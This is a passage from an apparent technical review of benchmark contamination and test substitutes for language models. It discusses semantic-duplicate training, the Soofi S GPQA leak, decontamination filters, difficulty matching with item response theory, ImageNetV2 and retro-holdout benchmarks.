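Contamination can also occur in reverse, when a model trains on reworded questions and then takes the original test. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) showed early on that training on rewordings of questions from benchmarks such as MMLU and GSM8K raised a model's scores on the originals, and that string-matching filters missed the rewordings.

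Spiesberger and colleagues asked how common such duplicates are and whether training on them also helps with other questions from the same benchmark. They call training on these duplicates soft contamination. They searched Olmo 3's training data and counted a text as a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test item. Every MBPP problem had a duplicate under this broad definition, which is unsurprising because any large collection of code will contain equivalents of beginners' Python exercises.

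The 76% figure for CodeForces is less certain. For each problem, a language model judged up to 100 of the most similar texts from each of five datasets. In a check against human labels, it wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of the pairs that were not duplicates. A stronger model rechecked the accepted pairs, but with hundreds of candidates per problem, even a small error rate can produce at least one false duplicate. The judge also missed 30% of the CodeForces pairs in which one problem contained the other, and the search covered only a small part of the pre-training data, both of which push the figure down.

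To measure the effect on scores, the researchers ran their half-benchmark experiments on Olmo 3 with both exact copies and machine-made semantic duplicates. The table gives percentage accuracy on the half of each benchmark covered in training and on the other half. The MuSR results are for the duplicates that differed most from the originals, and the ZebraLogic results are for the simple paraphrases.

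| Benchmark | Before training | After exact copies: covered / other half | After semantic duplicates: covered / other half | Related benchmark: before / after semantic duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0 | 87.9 / 87.3 | 87.5 / 87.9 | 28.3 / 29.8 |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9 | 48.4 / 43.4 | 39.2 / 36.2 | 50.1 / 49.3 |
| MBPP | 46.4 | 63.0 / 48.8 | 55.1 / 53.6 | 55.3 / 67.0 |

On MuSR, training on the duplicates helped as much as training on the originals, and it helped equally with problems that had no duplicate in the training set. On ZebraLogic, the duplicates barely helped, and a version that combined shuffling, substitution and paraphrasing lowered accuracy to about 28%. On MBPP, the duplicates raised accuracy on the other half of the benchmark by 7 points, but each score has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so the gain is not firmly established.

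Spiesberger and colleagues also trained the model on texts that resembled the test items without duplicating them. Scores hardly changed on MuSR and MBPP and fell on ZebraLogic. The researchers conclude that a similar topic is not enough to raise scores. But the evidence for MuSR is weak because Olmo's data contained nothing much like it, so even the closest texts were not very similar. It remains possible that any set of MuSR-like problems would have helped.

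Another experiment tested a lower level of contamination. From the MBPP search, the researchers estimated that about 4 in every 10,000 training examples duplicate any given test item. They wrote four duplicates for each of 125 MuSR problems and put these 500 texts into a training set of 10,000. They then compared the contaminated models with models trained on clean data, using the 125 problems without duplicates. After ten passes through the data, the contaminated models led by 11.4 points for Olmo 3, 9.9 for Qwen3-8B and 11.4 for Qwen3.5-9B. Part of Olmo 3's lead arose because the clean model's score fell from 57.4% after five passes to 51.0% after ten.

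Spiesberger and colleagues call this rate realistic, but it comes from short Python exercises, which are much more common than logic problems set in stories. MuSR duplicates made up 5% of the training set, whereas the search had found none in Olmo's own data. The result shows what could happen if a developer generated many problems of this type for training, not that existing MuSR scores are 10 points too high.

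### Cheating or learning?

Spiesberger and colleagues use the term "shallow generalisation" for gains that carry over to new items of the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks. They consider a basic objection, that developers may no longer be aiming for models that cope with unfamiliar tasks. If a developer can include every common task in the training data, a model may be useful even if all its generalisation is shallow. They accept this position as valid but reply that developers should then say openly that the test no longer measures performance on unseen kinds of problem. They also doubt that filling in between familiar examples, however well a model does it, is always equivalent to handling something new.

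The MBPP results suggest that some of the gain from training on semantic duplicates is ordinary learning, like a student's improvement from varied exercises. Training on MBPP's semantic duplicates raised accuracy on HumanEval, a separate programming benchmark, from 55.3% to 67.0%, while training on exact copies did not help. The gain on MuSR looks narrower, but the related benchmark was too hard for Olmo 3 to give a clear answer. For ZebraLogic, the comparison was with science questions, which are a poor test of skill at logic puzzles.

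The dispute is about whether the gain carries over to a different test of the same ability. The researchers recommend reporting results on such a test alongside each benchmark and choosing one on which the model scores well above chance. A generated substitute that keeps the benchmark's patterns cannot serve as this test, because a model that has learned only those patterns will do well on it too.

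### A reworded GPQA in the training data

In July 2026 the developers of Soofi S, an open model for German and English, disclosed that they had accidentally trained it on reworded questions from GPQA, an expert-written science test. Their report, *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026), explains that the team had deliberately included paraphrases of the training splits of 25 benchmarks, in both languages. GPQA has no training split, but its whole test is labeled "train" by default on the data-sharing site Hugging Face. The team's program selected data by label, so it included the test questions. Outsiders discovered the mistake by reading the published training data.

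The contamination had not been visible in the scores. During the main phase of training on this data, accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a subset of the test, rose gradually from 32.3% to 43.4%. HumanEval rose by 18.3 points over the same period and the science and mathematics part of MMLU by 9.0, so the increase looked normal. Together, the benchmark paraphrases made up only about 0.05% of the data for that phase.

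Nobody can tell how much of the 11-point rise was exposure gain without a second model trained on the same data minus GPQA. When Soofi S came out, The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026) reported that it beat a Nvidia model of the same architecture by 9.6 points on GPQA-Diamond, and attributed the lead to the mix of training data. That mix included GPQA, so exposure to the test may explain part of the lead.

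The team withdrew its GPQA results and recalculated the averages for every model in the comparison. It also found that three other benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, had entered the data in the same way, and disclosed them so that readers wouldn't mistake inflated scores for ability. According to The Decoder, a test on withheld data confirmed the model's other results, but Ellamind, the company that ran the test, belongs to the consortium.

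In future the team will use an approved list of practice portions and search the final training data for strings that overlap with its tests. The approved list should prevent a repeat, but the string search might well miss the same questions because they had been paraphrased and translated. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on another family of open models, describes a search for runs of eight matching tokens from 208 benchmarks. The search found contamination in at most 0.026% of documents in any type of data, but the report notes that this method does not find paraphrased or translated items.

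The case also shows that a paraphrased substitute can be contaminated before anyone uses it. An evaluator who reworded GPQA to test Soofi S fairly would produce questions much like those already in the model's training data.

### How long a substitute stays unseen

Once its makers publish a substitute, later models can train on it, just as they can on the original. If the substitute is a close rewording, publishing it also adds to the web a second version of every old question, with the same meaning.

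A generator can produce replacement questions cheaply. According to *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models*, FLAME, which writes questions from textbooks by working out the solution first, produced 1,854 problems for $515, or about 28 cents each before the cost of expert checking. A GPQA question cost roughly $270. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend benchmarks that draw fresh items from a growing pool, because they are harder to duplicate.

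Fresh items prevent a model from benefiting from memorized answers, but training on the generator's earlier output can still raise its score. In the MuSR experiment, training on regenerated problems raised accuracy on the other half of the benchmark to 86.2%, almost as high as training on exact copies. Training on a large amount of a generator's output may therefore make its future output unsuitable as a held-out test, even with a new random seed.

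This is probably a bigger problem when the items are less varied. Training on exact copies of MBPP problems helped mainly with those problems, so testing on newly drawn ones would have removed most of the gain. MBPP's exercises have little in common beyond being short Python functions, whereas MuSR's problems share a few patterns. By the same reasoning, a generator with 100 fixed templates should stop being a useful test sooner than one that draws on whole textbooks. Keeping the generator secret would help, but outsiders could not then check its questions.

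FLAME looked for signs that models had already seen its questions by hiding one wrong answer option and asking Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 to supply it, given the question and the options before it. The test used only questions whose options were numbers, formulas or at most five words, so that exact matches would be meaningful. All three models guessed far fewer hidden options correctly on the generated questions than on three published benchmarks.

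This is to be expected for questions that did not exist when the models were trained. The rate was not zero, however, which is the more useful result. The developers suspect that some sets of options follow a pattern, such as a series of numbers, which lets a model guess the next one. A few correct guesses therefore do not prove contamination, and the rate on new questions gives a baseline for judging the rate on old ones. But the test detects only word-for-word memory, so it would not reveal that a model had been trained on other FLAME questions. The developers propose regenerating the benchmark when it leaks, but they did not test how well that works.

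Developers can keep both originals and substitutes useful for longer by removing reworded items from their training data. All the standard filters that Spiesberger and colleagues tried, combined, removed only 10.9% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP ones. Nvidia describes a more thorough method in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (NVIDIA, 2026). It reduces each training example to its problem statement, then compares this with every benchmark question by shared strings of text and by embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. A language model examines the closest pairs and decides whether the training example copies the question, paraphrases it, or gives away its answer or method, and Nvidia removes the severe cases.

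To test the filter, Nvidia made over 10,000 altered versions of questions from GPQA Diamond and Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work. The alterations included typing errors, paraphrases, translations and more abstract versions, and were similar to the methods used to make substitutes. The language model flagged 79.1% of the altered GPQA questions and 87.5% of the altered Terminal-Bench questions, and wrongly flagged only one of a similar number of unrelated texts. The filter removed 20,671 examples from the real post-training data, about 0.09% of the total. The removed examples matched 6.0% of the questions in 30 benchmarks.

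The language model missed about a fifth of the altered GPQA questions, and Nvidia ran this check only on post-training data, not on the much larger collection used for pre-training. Filtering also requires having the benchmark's questions. A filter built for a public test should catch many copies of a substitute that closely rewords it. But developers can't search for new questions that a substitute's makers keep secret, so leaked copies may stay in the training data unnoticed.

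## Whether the substitute is as hard as the original

Even a substitute that no model has seen can mislead if it is easier or harder than the original, because the difference in difficulty affects the gap between the two scores.

### Difficulty depends on who takes the test

The simplest measure of a question's difficulty is the share of test-takers who get it right. But as *Analyzing Force Concept Inventory with Item Response Theory* (2010) explains, using a physics test, a low share can mean either that the question is hard or that the group is weak. Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, separates the two by giving each question and each test-taker their own numbers. In a common version,

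> P(correct) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−(aθ − b)))

θ is the test-taker's ability and b is the question's difficulty. The guessing rate, c, is 0.25 for a question with four options and about zero for an open-ended one. The last number, a, is the question's discrimination, or how sharply the chance of a correct answer rises with ability.

Two questions can therefore be equally hard for one model and not for another. Suppose an open-ended original has a = 1 and b = 0, while its substitute has a = 0.5 and b = 0.5:

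| Question | Weak model (θ = −1) | Average model (θ = 0) | Strong model (θ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 27% | 50% | 73% |
| Substitute | 27% | 38% | 50% |

A designer who compared the original and the substitute on a weak model would find no difference. A strong, uncontaminated model would score 23 points lower on the substitute, and that drop could easily be mistaken for evidence of contamination.

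### Generated reading questions that were too easy

*What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (Gill, Ravichander and Marasović, 2025) compares two reading tests with new versions written by a language model. Crowdworkers wrote the original questions, which are about Wikipedia passages. CondaQA tests whether a reader understands what follows from a negative statement. DROP requires counting, comparing or calculating with facts from the passage. People answer 91.9% of CondaQA's questions correctly, while OpenAI's o3-mini answers 72.4% correctly.

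The tests also contain small edits that can change the right answer. In one CondaQA passage, nearly all of a man's possessions are destroyed except a guitar and a car. An edit adds the guitar to the destroyed items, which changes the answer to whether he could play it afterwards. In DROP, an edit may add a step to the question. One question asks how much more a painting sold for in 2007 than another did in 2008, and its edited version compares a 2016 sale with those two combined. A model that answers both the original and its edited versions correctly is less likely to be relying on a cue that happens to give the right answer.

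The team first prompted GPT-4 Turbo with the instructions written for the crowdworkers. Of the resulting questions, 62.5% for DROP and at most a quarter for CondaQA followed the original guidelines. The team then wrote new prompts, had the model produce eight questions per passage, and filtered out bad ones with further model calls. One filter removed CondaQA questions that gave away the negation by restating it, and another removed DROP questions that needed outside knowledge of a sport. Adding examples of different types of reasoning helped with DROP, but a similar addition cut the share of valid CondaQA questions from 81% to 38%.

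Each prompt was tried on only 16 passages. The best prompts produced 81% valid questions for CondaQA and 100% for DROP, but the figures fell to 72.8% and 88.7% on samples of more than 100. Validity varied more among edits. For CondaQA, 98.2% of edits that reversed a negation were valid, but for DROP, only 65% of edits that added a step to a question were valid.

These figures look low for a test, but people also disagree about the human-written questions. Gill and colleagues asked 16 language-processing researchers and doctoral students to compare generated and human-written items without knowing which was which. The participants judged 64.5% of the generated CondaQA questions valid, compared with 58.1% of the originals. They preferred the generated version more often in five of six types of comparison, though sometimes by as little as 11 items to 10. The exception was added steps in DROP,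 where they preferred the human version 11 to 6. Gill and colleagues suggest that the generated items did well because they were simpler and followed the guidelines more closely, whereas the crowdworkers sometimes added their own flourishes.

The team then tested five models on valid items. Three people answered each generated question, and the team kept only questions on which at least two agreed. Each cell below gives the score on the original, then on the generated version. The DROP score for single questions measures word overlap between the response and the answer key.

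| Model | CondaQA: single questions | CondaQA: whole sets | DROP: single questions | DROP: question and edit both correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.7 → 79.7 | 39.5 → 45.5 | 59.3 → 81.8 | 28.0 → 56.0 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 → 84.1 | 37.2 → 47.7 | 61.7 → 84.8 | 34.0 → 60.0 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 → 83.1 | 41.9 → 52.3 | 74.3 → 90.9 | 60.0 → 76.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0 → 81.4 | 51.2 → 36.4 | 50.5 → 74.6 | 28.0 → 30.0 |
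| Qwen2.5 72B | 70.7 → 76.3 | 39.5 → 38.6 | 57.9 → 75.8 | 22.0 → 44.0 |

Most scores were higher on the generated questions than on the originals. Contamination cannot explain this, because exposure to the originals would have raised the scores on the originals. But the DROP result is weaker than it looks, because the team took only original questions that already had a human-written edit, and these were unusually hard. GPT-4o scored 83.1 on 1,000 questions from the full DROP test and 84.8 on the generated version, so replacing the full test with the generated questions would have hardly changed its score.

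The generated questions may still be easier than comparable originals. Nearly all of them (96.6%) have numerical answers, compared with 61.6% in the full DROP test, and the scoring gives no credit for a near miss on a number. But DROP's crowdworkers could submit only questions that an older reading model got wrong. Gill and colleagues did not require this of GPT-4 Turbo's questions, so part of the difference in difficulty may come from that requirement rather than from who wrote the questions.

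CondaQA gives better evidence, because o3-mini and Llama scored about the same on the small sample of originals as on the larger set. On average, models scored 7 points higher on the generated questions. With samples of around 60 questions, each score has a standard error of about 5 points, so the difference is modest.

The ranking on CondaQA changed too, with GPT-4o moving from last to first. Gill and colleagues conclude that generated tests can't yet reliably replace human-written ones, even for comparing models. But the generated CondaQA test may have barely ranked the models. When the team gave them each passage in a separate chat, all five scored between 79.7% and 83.1% on the generated questions, a spread of two questions out of 59. On DROP, the five models ranked in the same order on single questions in both versions.

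The examples in the paper suggest why the generated questions are easier. A crowdworker asked how many more yards the last touchdown of an American football game covered than the first, so the reader has to find both and subtract. GPT-4 Turbo asked about the same game how many touchdowns Kevin Smith scored in total, and the passage describes the last one as "his second of the game". On CondaQA, the human-written questions averaged 27 words and the generated ones 18.

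Gill and colleagues also suggest that their prompts and filters may have made the questions more valid but easier. This seems likely, since a model can most reliably write and check questions it can easily answer. Requiring two out of three people to agree on the answer may also have removed more hard questions than easy ones. To aim for difficulty directly, a designer would have to collect human answers and test models after each change to the prompt. The human answers for this one comparison cost $1,744.

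AI-written exam questions may also be easier for people, though the evidence is limited. *Assessing the Utility of AI Versus Human-Created MCQs in Pediatric Medical Education* describes an exam with 25 AI-written and 25 human-written questions. The 159 examinees got 66% of the AI-written questions right and 56% or 59% of the human-written ones (the paper gives both figures). With so few questions, the difference was not statistically significant.

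### Synthetic mistakes are easier to grade

Some tests need synthetic answers as well as questions. To measure how well a model grades mathematics homework, for example, a designer might have other models write the students' answers. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared such answers with real ones in *RealMath-Eval*. They collected 224 handwritten responses to 14 high-school exam problems and had language models of varying strength write another 224. Human experts and then four models graded both sets.

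| Grading model | Exact score: synthetic answers | Exact score: real answers | Off by 2 points or more: synthetic | Off by 2 points or more: real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67.6% | 37.7% | 12.8% | 28.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 51.6% | 33.9% | 26.9% | 41.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 57.8% | 37.9% | 17.4% | 26.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 37.4% | 25.9% | 43.4% | 48.7% |

All four models graded the real answers less accurately than the generated ones. A second human grader marked 50 of the real answers, gave the same score as the first on 82% of them, and never differed by 2 points or more, so unclear marking rules can't explain the models' errors.

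Mao and colleagues think real students' mistakes are less predictable than synthetic ones. A small language model gave some part of the next step in a faulty solution an average probability of 0.33 when the mistake was synthetic and 0.11 when it was real. The synthetic mistakes also fell into tighter groups of similar errors. Untidy presentation seems to matter less. When they rewrote 72 badly graded student answers in a standard style, the grading model was still at least 2 points off on 88.9% of them.

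The experiment covers only 14 problems, and only the real answers went through handwriting recognition, which may have introduced errors despite the researchers' checks. Still, a grading test made from synthetic answers would have overstated these models' accuracy on real homework by 12 to 30 points. It would have ranked the models almost correctly, since only Qwen and Gemini changed places, and they were practically tied on the real answers.

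### How a substitute becomes harder

Generated questions can also be harder than the originals, sometimes because they take more steps to solve. A model that gets each step of a calculation right 97% of the time will solve 91% of three-step problems but only 86% of five-step ones. Larger numbers, as in the GSM-Symbolic templates, have a similar effect because they make the model more likely to get each step wrong.

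The generated version of the acid-base question from Sun and colleagues is harder than the original because it requires more reasoning. A model needs only one fact to answer the original, but for the generated version it must know several reactions and see what they have in common.

In a multiple-choice test, however, the difficulty also depends on the wrong options. Another original question in the same paper asks how the Sun affects the oceans, and the correct answer is that it influences the formation of waves. The generated "analysis" version asks how solar radiation, ocean currents and temperature gradients interact to affect the global climate. Although this sounds much harder, a model could reject two of the wrong options without analysing anything. One attributes most ocean currents to geothermal activity, and the other states that the Sun heats the oceans evenly at all latitudes.

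Adding answer options lowers the chance of a lucky guess, which affects weak models most. A model that can answer 40% of the questions and guesses on the rest will score 55% with four options and 50% with six. A model that can answer 90% will lose less than a percentage point.

An added option may also be true. In the same ocean example, the rewording method MPA adds the option that the Sun affects the ocean's salinity. This is true because evaporation leaves salt behind, but only the option about waves is scored as correct. Another method adds the option that the Sun generates tides directly. The Moon has more influence on tides, but the Sun's gravity also contributes. Knowledge of these facts could make the keyed answer harder for a model to choose.

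### Wrong answer keys

Suppose a clean model would answer 90% of a test's questions correctly, but 5% of the answers in the substitute's key are wrong and the model's responses never match them. If the errors are spread evenly over the questions, its score will be

> 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855, or 85.5%

The model's score falls 4.5 points even though neither its ability nor the questions have changed. If the original's key was correct, this drop looks the same as a small gain on the original from exposure to it. A model with a true accuracy of 40% would lose only 2 points, so wrong keys lower strong models' scores the most.

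The drop depends on the difference between the error rates of the two tests' answer keys. If the original's key had equally many errors, a clean model would show no gap. The drop also depends on which questions have wrong answers in the key. A generator is more likely to get hard questions wrong, and the model being tested would have missed some of those anyway. If it would have answered only half of the affected questions correctly, it would lose 2.5 points instead of 4.5.

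Errors that come from reusing the original answer key are worse, because they can reward contamination. For example, MPA narrowed the voting-age question to the United States, but the original answer was presumably that the age depends on the country. Under the original key, a clean model that answers 18 would lose the point, while a contaminated model that repeats the memorised answer would get it.

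Item response theory can help find some of these errors. A question has negative discrimination if stronger test-takers get it wrong more often than weaker ones. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Q&A Test* (2025) found several such questions in a 22-question model-written test taken by students, and treats negative discrimination as a warning that the key may be wrong. A benchmark designer could run the same check with models as the test-takers. But the check can raise false alarms if weaker models have memorised an answer that stronger, uncontaminated models don't know, and it can miss an error if the strongest models make the same mistake as the generator.

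### What exam makers have learned from cloned questions

People who write exams for humans have long had to replace questions that leak. *Automated Item Generation* (Westacott, Badger and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that one professionally developed question costs $1,500 to $2,500. Exam makers therefore also generate questions from templates, and have studied whether the resulting questions are equally hard.

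*Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation*, a critical review of the field, distinguishes two kinds of variable in a question template. Incidentals, such as a person's name, should not affect difficulty, while radicals should change it. Questions that differ only in incidentals are called clones. GSM-Symbolic treated the size of the numbers as an incidental, but for some models it turned out to be a radical.

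Clones sometimes work well as substitutes. *An Analysis of Similarities in Item Functioning* found that antonym and analogy questions made from the same template had very similar difficulties on the GRE, a US graduate admissions test. In a simulation, using only the average properties of each family of questions reduced the precision of ability estimates by less than 10%.

Results for picture puzzles were less encouraging. *An item response theory analysis of the matrix reasoning item bank (MaRs-IB)* (Zorowitz, Chierchia and colleagues, 2023) studied puzzles in which people complete a three-by-three grid of shapes by working out its rules. The set had 64 templates with six clones each. Clones of a template had the same number of shapes and rules but differed in the shapes used or in how the designers had made the wrong options. Each of 1,501 people answered 16 puzzles, which gave about 62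 responses per clone.

The choice of wrong options alone changed accuracy by about 20 points. Even among clones with the same kind of wrong options, difficulty differed by an average of 0.705 on the b scale, or roughly 13 points of accuracy for an average person. The measured features did not explain 35.1% of the variation in difficulty across all the clones.

Westacott and colleagues used software to vary details such as the patient's age, symptoms and test results in 50 medical exam questions, then built four exams from these clones. They expected the exams to be equally hard. Each of 2,218 final-year students from 12 British medical schools took one of the four.

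The share of correct answers differed by at least 15 percentage points between variants for 21 of the 46 questions that the researchers kept. For a question about kidney stones, the share ranged from 30% to 60%, apparently depending on whether the pain ran from "loin to groin", the textbook description. In a question about chronic lung disease, students did worse if the patient had lost 2 kilograms, probably because they suspected cancer and ordered the wrong scan.

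Students at each school took only one exam, so some of the differences may come from the schools. Better-prepared students could explain why the averages for the four exams ranged from 55% to 65%, but are less likely to explain a 30-point difference on a single question.

Panels of experts had estimated in advance how a barely competent student would do on each variant. Their estimates for the kidney-stone question ranged only from 52% to 60%. Westacott and colleagues suggest that experienced doctors recognise a disease however the question describes it, while students rely on key phrases. If so, the variants differed much more in difficulty for novices than for experts. This should make benchmark designers cautious about relying on human reviewers to confirm that a reworded question is as hard as the original.

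One template in the study also produced variants with more than one right answer, which made its answer key unreliable. The problem did not show up in the exam statistics, and the researchers found it only by reading the variants.

### Calibrating a family of questions

Exam makers don't have to assume that clones are equal. They can calibrate them, which means giving them to a sample of test-takers and estimating their difficulty. Zorowitz and colleagues split each clone's difficulty into parts:

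> difficulty of a clone = overall average + effect of the template's features + rest of the template's effect + effect of the clone's features + rest of the clone's effect

In their puzzles, each additional shape per cell lowered an average person's accuracy by about 11 points, and each additional rule lowered it by about 10. Together, the two features explained 67.6% of the differences between templates, so a designer could predict much of a new template's difficulty before anyone tried it.

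If the last term is close to zero, as the GRE results suggest for antonyms and analogies, designers can calibrate a template once and then use new clones without trying them out, but if it is large, they have to test every clone. In *Analysis of Data From an Admissions Test With Item Models*, Sinharay and Johnson (2005) propose statistical checks for how closely the questions from one template match, but note that scoring tests built from templates needs more research.

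Zorowitz and colleagues calibrated each clone individually and used the estimates to assemble five new tests, which worked well with another 600 people. A benchmark designer could similarly generate more variants than needed and choose a set that matches the original's difficulty.

### Why models are harder to calibrate on than people

Calibration works for an exam because the people in the sample resemble those who will take it later. Language models have no such stable population, since next year's models may be much stronger than any in the sample. The table at the beginning of this section shows how two questions can be equally hard for weak models but not for strong ones. Difficulty estimates from human test-takers don't solve this, because people and models find different things hard. For example, clean models often changed their answers on MMLU when the options were reordered, which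 few people would do.

Models are also fewer and less independent than human test-takers. A traditional guideline cited in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Q&A Test* is that reliably estimating a question's difficulty and discrimination takes about 500 people, although 50 to 100 may be enough under favourable conditions. A designer is unlikely to find 50 uncontaminated models, and several of those available may be versions of the same model or have learned from the same data.

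The formula also assumes that a single number describes a test-taker's ability on every question. A model may read well but calculate badly, in which case larger numbers will lower its score more than its overall ability suggests. Contamination also breaks the assumption, because a model that has seen some of the questions will do better on them than its ability on the rest suggests. Including contaminated models in the calibration would make the original seem easier than it is, and the substitute harder by comparison.

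Differences in difficulty between an original question and its clones are easier to measure with models than with people. A person who has solved one clone remembers it when solving the next, so exam makers have to give different clones to different groups, which may not be equally able. A model that isn't being trained on the test starts each attempt afresh, so designers can give every clean model the original and all of its clones, several times each, and measure the differences directly.

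To check whether the substitute is as hard as the original, evaluators need clean models, meaning ones not trained on the original, that are as strong as the models they want to test. For an old public benchmark, the models most likely to be clean are those trained before its publication, and these are usually too weak to show how hard the substitute is for a current model.

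## Whether a lower score shows contamination

A model may score lower on a substitute test because it had seen the original or because the two sets of questions differ. Image classification researchers had to distinguish between these explanations before language models became common, and they needed two attempts to do it.

### ImageNetV2: new photographs, lower scores

By 2019, researchers had spent almost a decade comparing models on the same ImageNet images. The models had not trained on those images, but their designers had repeatedly kept whichever settings scored best on them, which could also inflate the scores. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked for this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by building ImageNetV2, a new test of 10,000 images. They took candidate photos from the same site as ImageNet's makers, Flickr, and from about the same years. Paid online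 workers then followed instructions modelled on ImageNet's to pick out the photos that showed a given object.

Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points. The best model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, an influential early network, from 56.5% to 44.0%. Recht and colleagues divided the gap into three parts:

> gap = effect of tuning to the original + difference between the two sets of images + sampling error

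Sampling error was only about 1 point. Nobody can separate the effect of tuning from a difference in difficulty for a single model, so the researchers compared many. Newer models came from more rounds of tuning on the original images, so if tuning had caused the drop, their scores should have fallen the most. But the ranking hardly changed, and each extra point on the original test went with 1.1 extra points on the new one. The researchers concluded that the new images were slightly harder.

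Two more test sets from the same pool of photos supported this. The researchers had recorded each photo's selection frequency, the share of workers who agreed that it showed the named object. They tried three rules for choosing photos:

| Rule for choosing photos | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy from the original |
|---|---|---|
| Match the original's selection frequencies | 73% | −11.8 points |
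| Take photos that at least 70% of workers selected | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Take the most often selected photos | 93% | +2.1 points |

All three sets had correct labels, but accuracy varied by 14 points depending on the rule. A designer who had used the third rule would have found no drop.

The stable ranking is weaker evidence than it may seem. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking would also have held if tuning had raised every model's score by the same amount. Likewise, if all the models in a comparison have seen the original test and gained equally from it, their order on a substitute will not reveal the contamination.

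### Why the matched photos were harder

The first rule was meant to make the two tests equally hard, but scores still fell by 11.8 points under it. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced most of that drop to the matching process.

Only about ten workers had judged each photo, so the selection frequencies were noisy. The Flickr pool contained many unclear photos, and some of them got high frequencies by luck. The original images had already passed a quality check, so their high frequencies more often reflected clear images. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching a pile of fair coins with a pile of coins that always land heads. If every coin is flipped ten times, a few of the fair ones will land heads every time and match the rigged coins, but they would almost certainly land tails at least once in another ten flips.

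In a simplified model of the process, the matched set is a mixture of photos as good as the originals and photos no better than the unfiltered pool:

> share as good as the originals = n / (n + α + β)

Here n is the number of workers per photo, and α and β describe how selection frequencies are spread in the pool. If α and β are both 2, the share is 71% with 10 workers and 91% with 40.

When 40 new workers viewed each photo, they selected the original images 85.2% of the time on average and the new ones 80.7%. In the earlier data, the new images had a slightly higher average. Correcting for this difference explained 8.1 points of the 11.7-point average drop in score, leaving 3.6 points (± 1.5) that could come from tuning or from other differences between the images. Newer models had lost less than older ones before the correction, but lost about the same amount after it.

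The same problem arises when a designer generates many questions and keeps those that seem as hard as the originals. Suppose most of the questions are too easy, so the designer keeps the ones that a few clean models got wrong. Some of those wrong answers will be chance mistakes that the models won't repeat, so the substitute will be easier than the designer measured. This could hide an exposure gain. The designer therefore needs to measure the difficulty again, with fresh answers, after choosing the questions.

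### Retro-holdouts: checking the match first

In *Benchmark Inflation*, Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024) tried to rule out a difference between the tests before comparing scores. They call their substitute a retro-holdout, a held-out test built after the original's release. People wrote all of its questions without help from language models, so it isn't a generated substitute, but it is a standard that a generated one could try to meet.

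The team based its new questions on TruthfulQA. TruthfulQA's makers had removed many of the questions that a version of GPT-3 answered correctly, and nobody can repeat that filtering because that version is no longer available. The team therefore used only the unfiltered questions in the category "Misconceptions". For each new question, a writer took a random original question and tried to match its topic and sentence structure without copying it.

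The new set had to pass four checks. Each starts from the hypothesis that both sets come from the same source, and the set fails if the data contradict this at the 5% level:

| Check | Expected if the source is the same | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in the scores of three older models | 0 points | GPT-NeoX-20B: −1.3 ± 2.8; Babbage-002: −1.2 ± 7.4; Davinci-002: −3.3 ± 8.0 |
| A small language model, BERT, learns to sort questions by set | 50% correct | 53.7% ± 3.3 |
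| People pick the new question out of three | 33.3% correct | 31.3% ± 7.1 |
| Similarity of the questions within each set, by their embeddings | p-value above 5% | 6.7% for the original, 93.5% for the new set |

After the set passed, the team tested twenty newer models on both versions, and some scored up to 16 points higher on the original. The inflation was 13.1 points for GPT-3.5, 11.1 for GPT-4 and 8.5 for Mistral 7B. In an earlier study, these models had supplied a hidden wrong answer from TruthfulQA word for word in 10%, 12% and 15% of cases, respectively. Mistral 7B had the best recall but the smallest inflation, though three models are too few to establish a pattern.

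Haimes and colleagues conclude that any significant gap must come from "evaluation gaming", meaning any influence of the public test on a model's development. That would follow if the two sets were equally hard, but the four checks cannot establish this, because a small or noisy test can miss a real difference. Davinci-002's result of −3.3 ± 8.0 is compatible with a true difference anywhere from 11 points in one direction to 5 in the other. Unequal difficulty could therefore explain Mistral 7B's gap of 8.5 points, though a gap of 16 points is hard to explain that way.

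The result for GPT-NeoX-20B is more precise, but all three models are weak because they had to predate TruthfulQA. The researchers illustrate the problem with a primary-school pupil who takes two mathematics tests, one covering the whole school curriculum and the other leaving out the upper years but including university topics. The pupil will get about the same score on both. They tried to make the old models more capable by showing them five sample questions, giving them a more helpful prompt or letting them choose several answers. This helps somewhat, but the models are still weaker than GPT-4.

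The writers also revised their questions until the set passed, using tools that highlighted telltale words and unusual questions. This is a sensible way to remove differences in style, but after enough revisions, a set can pass a noisy check partly by luck, as the Flickr photos did. A final round with new judges and new model answers would have been more convincing.

### Sampling error and equivalence

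How large a difference can a check detect? Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from all the questions its makers could have written. The standard error of a score p on n questions is then √(p(1 − p)/n). For a model that scores about 80% on two unrelated tests of 1,000 questions each, the 95% margin on the gap is

> 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000 + 0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) = 0.035

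or 3.5 points. A model with no exposure gain, on two equally hard tests, could easily show a gap of 3 points in either direction.

Pairing each substitute question with its original narrows this margin. The formula that Miller gives for two models on the same questions, which uses the correlation between their results, works equally well for one model on two versions:

> standard error of the gap = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × SE₁ × SE₂ × correlation)

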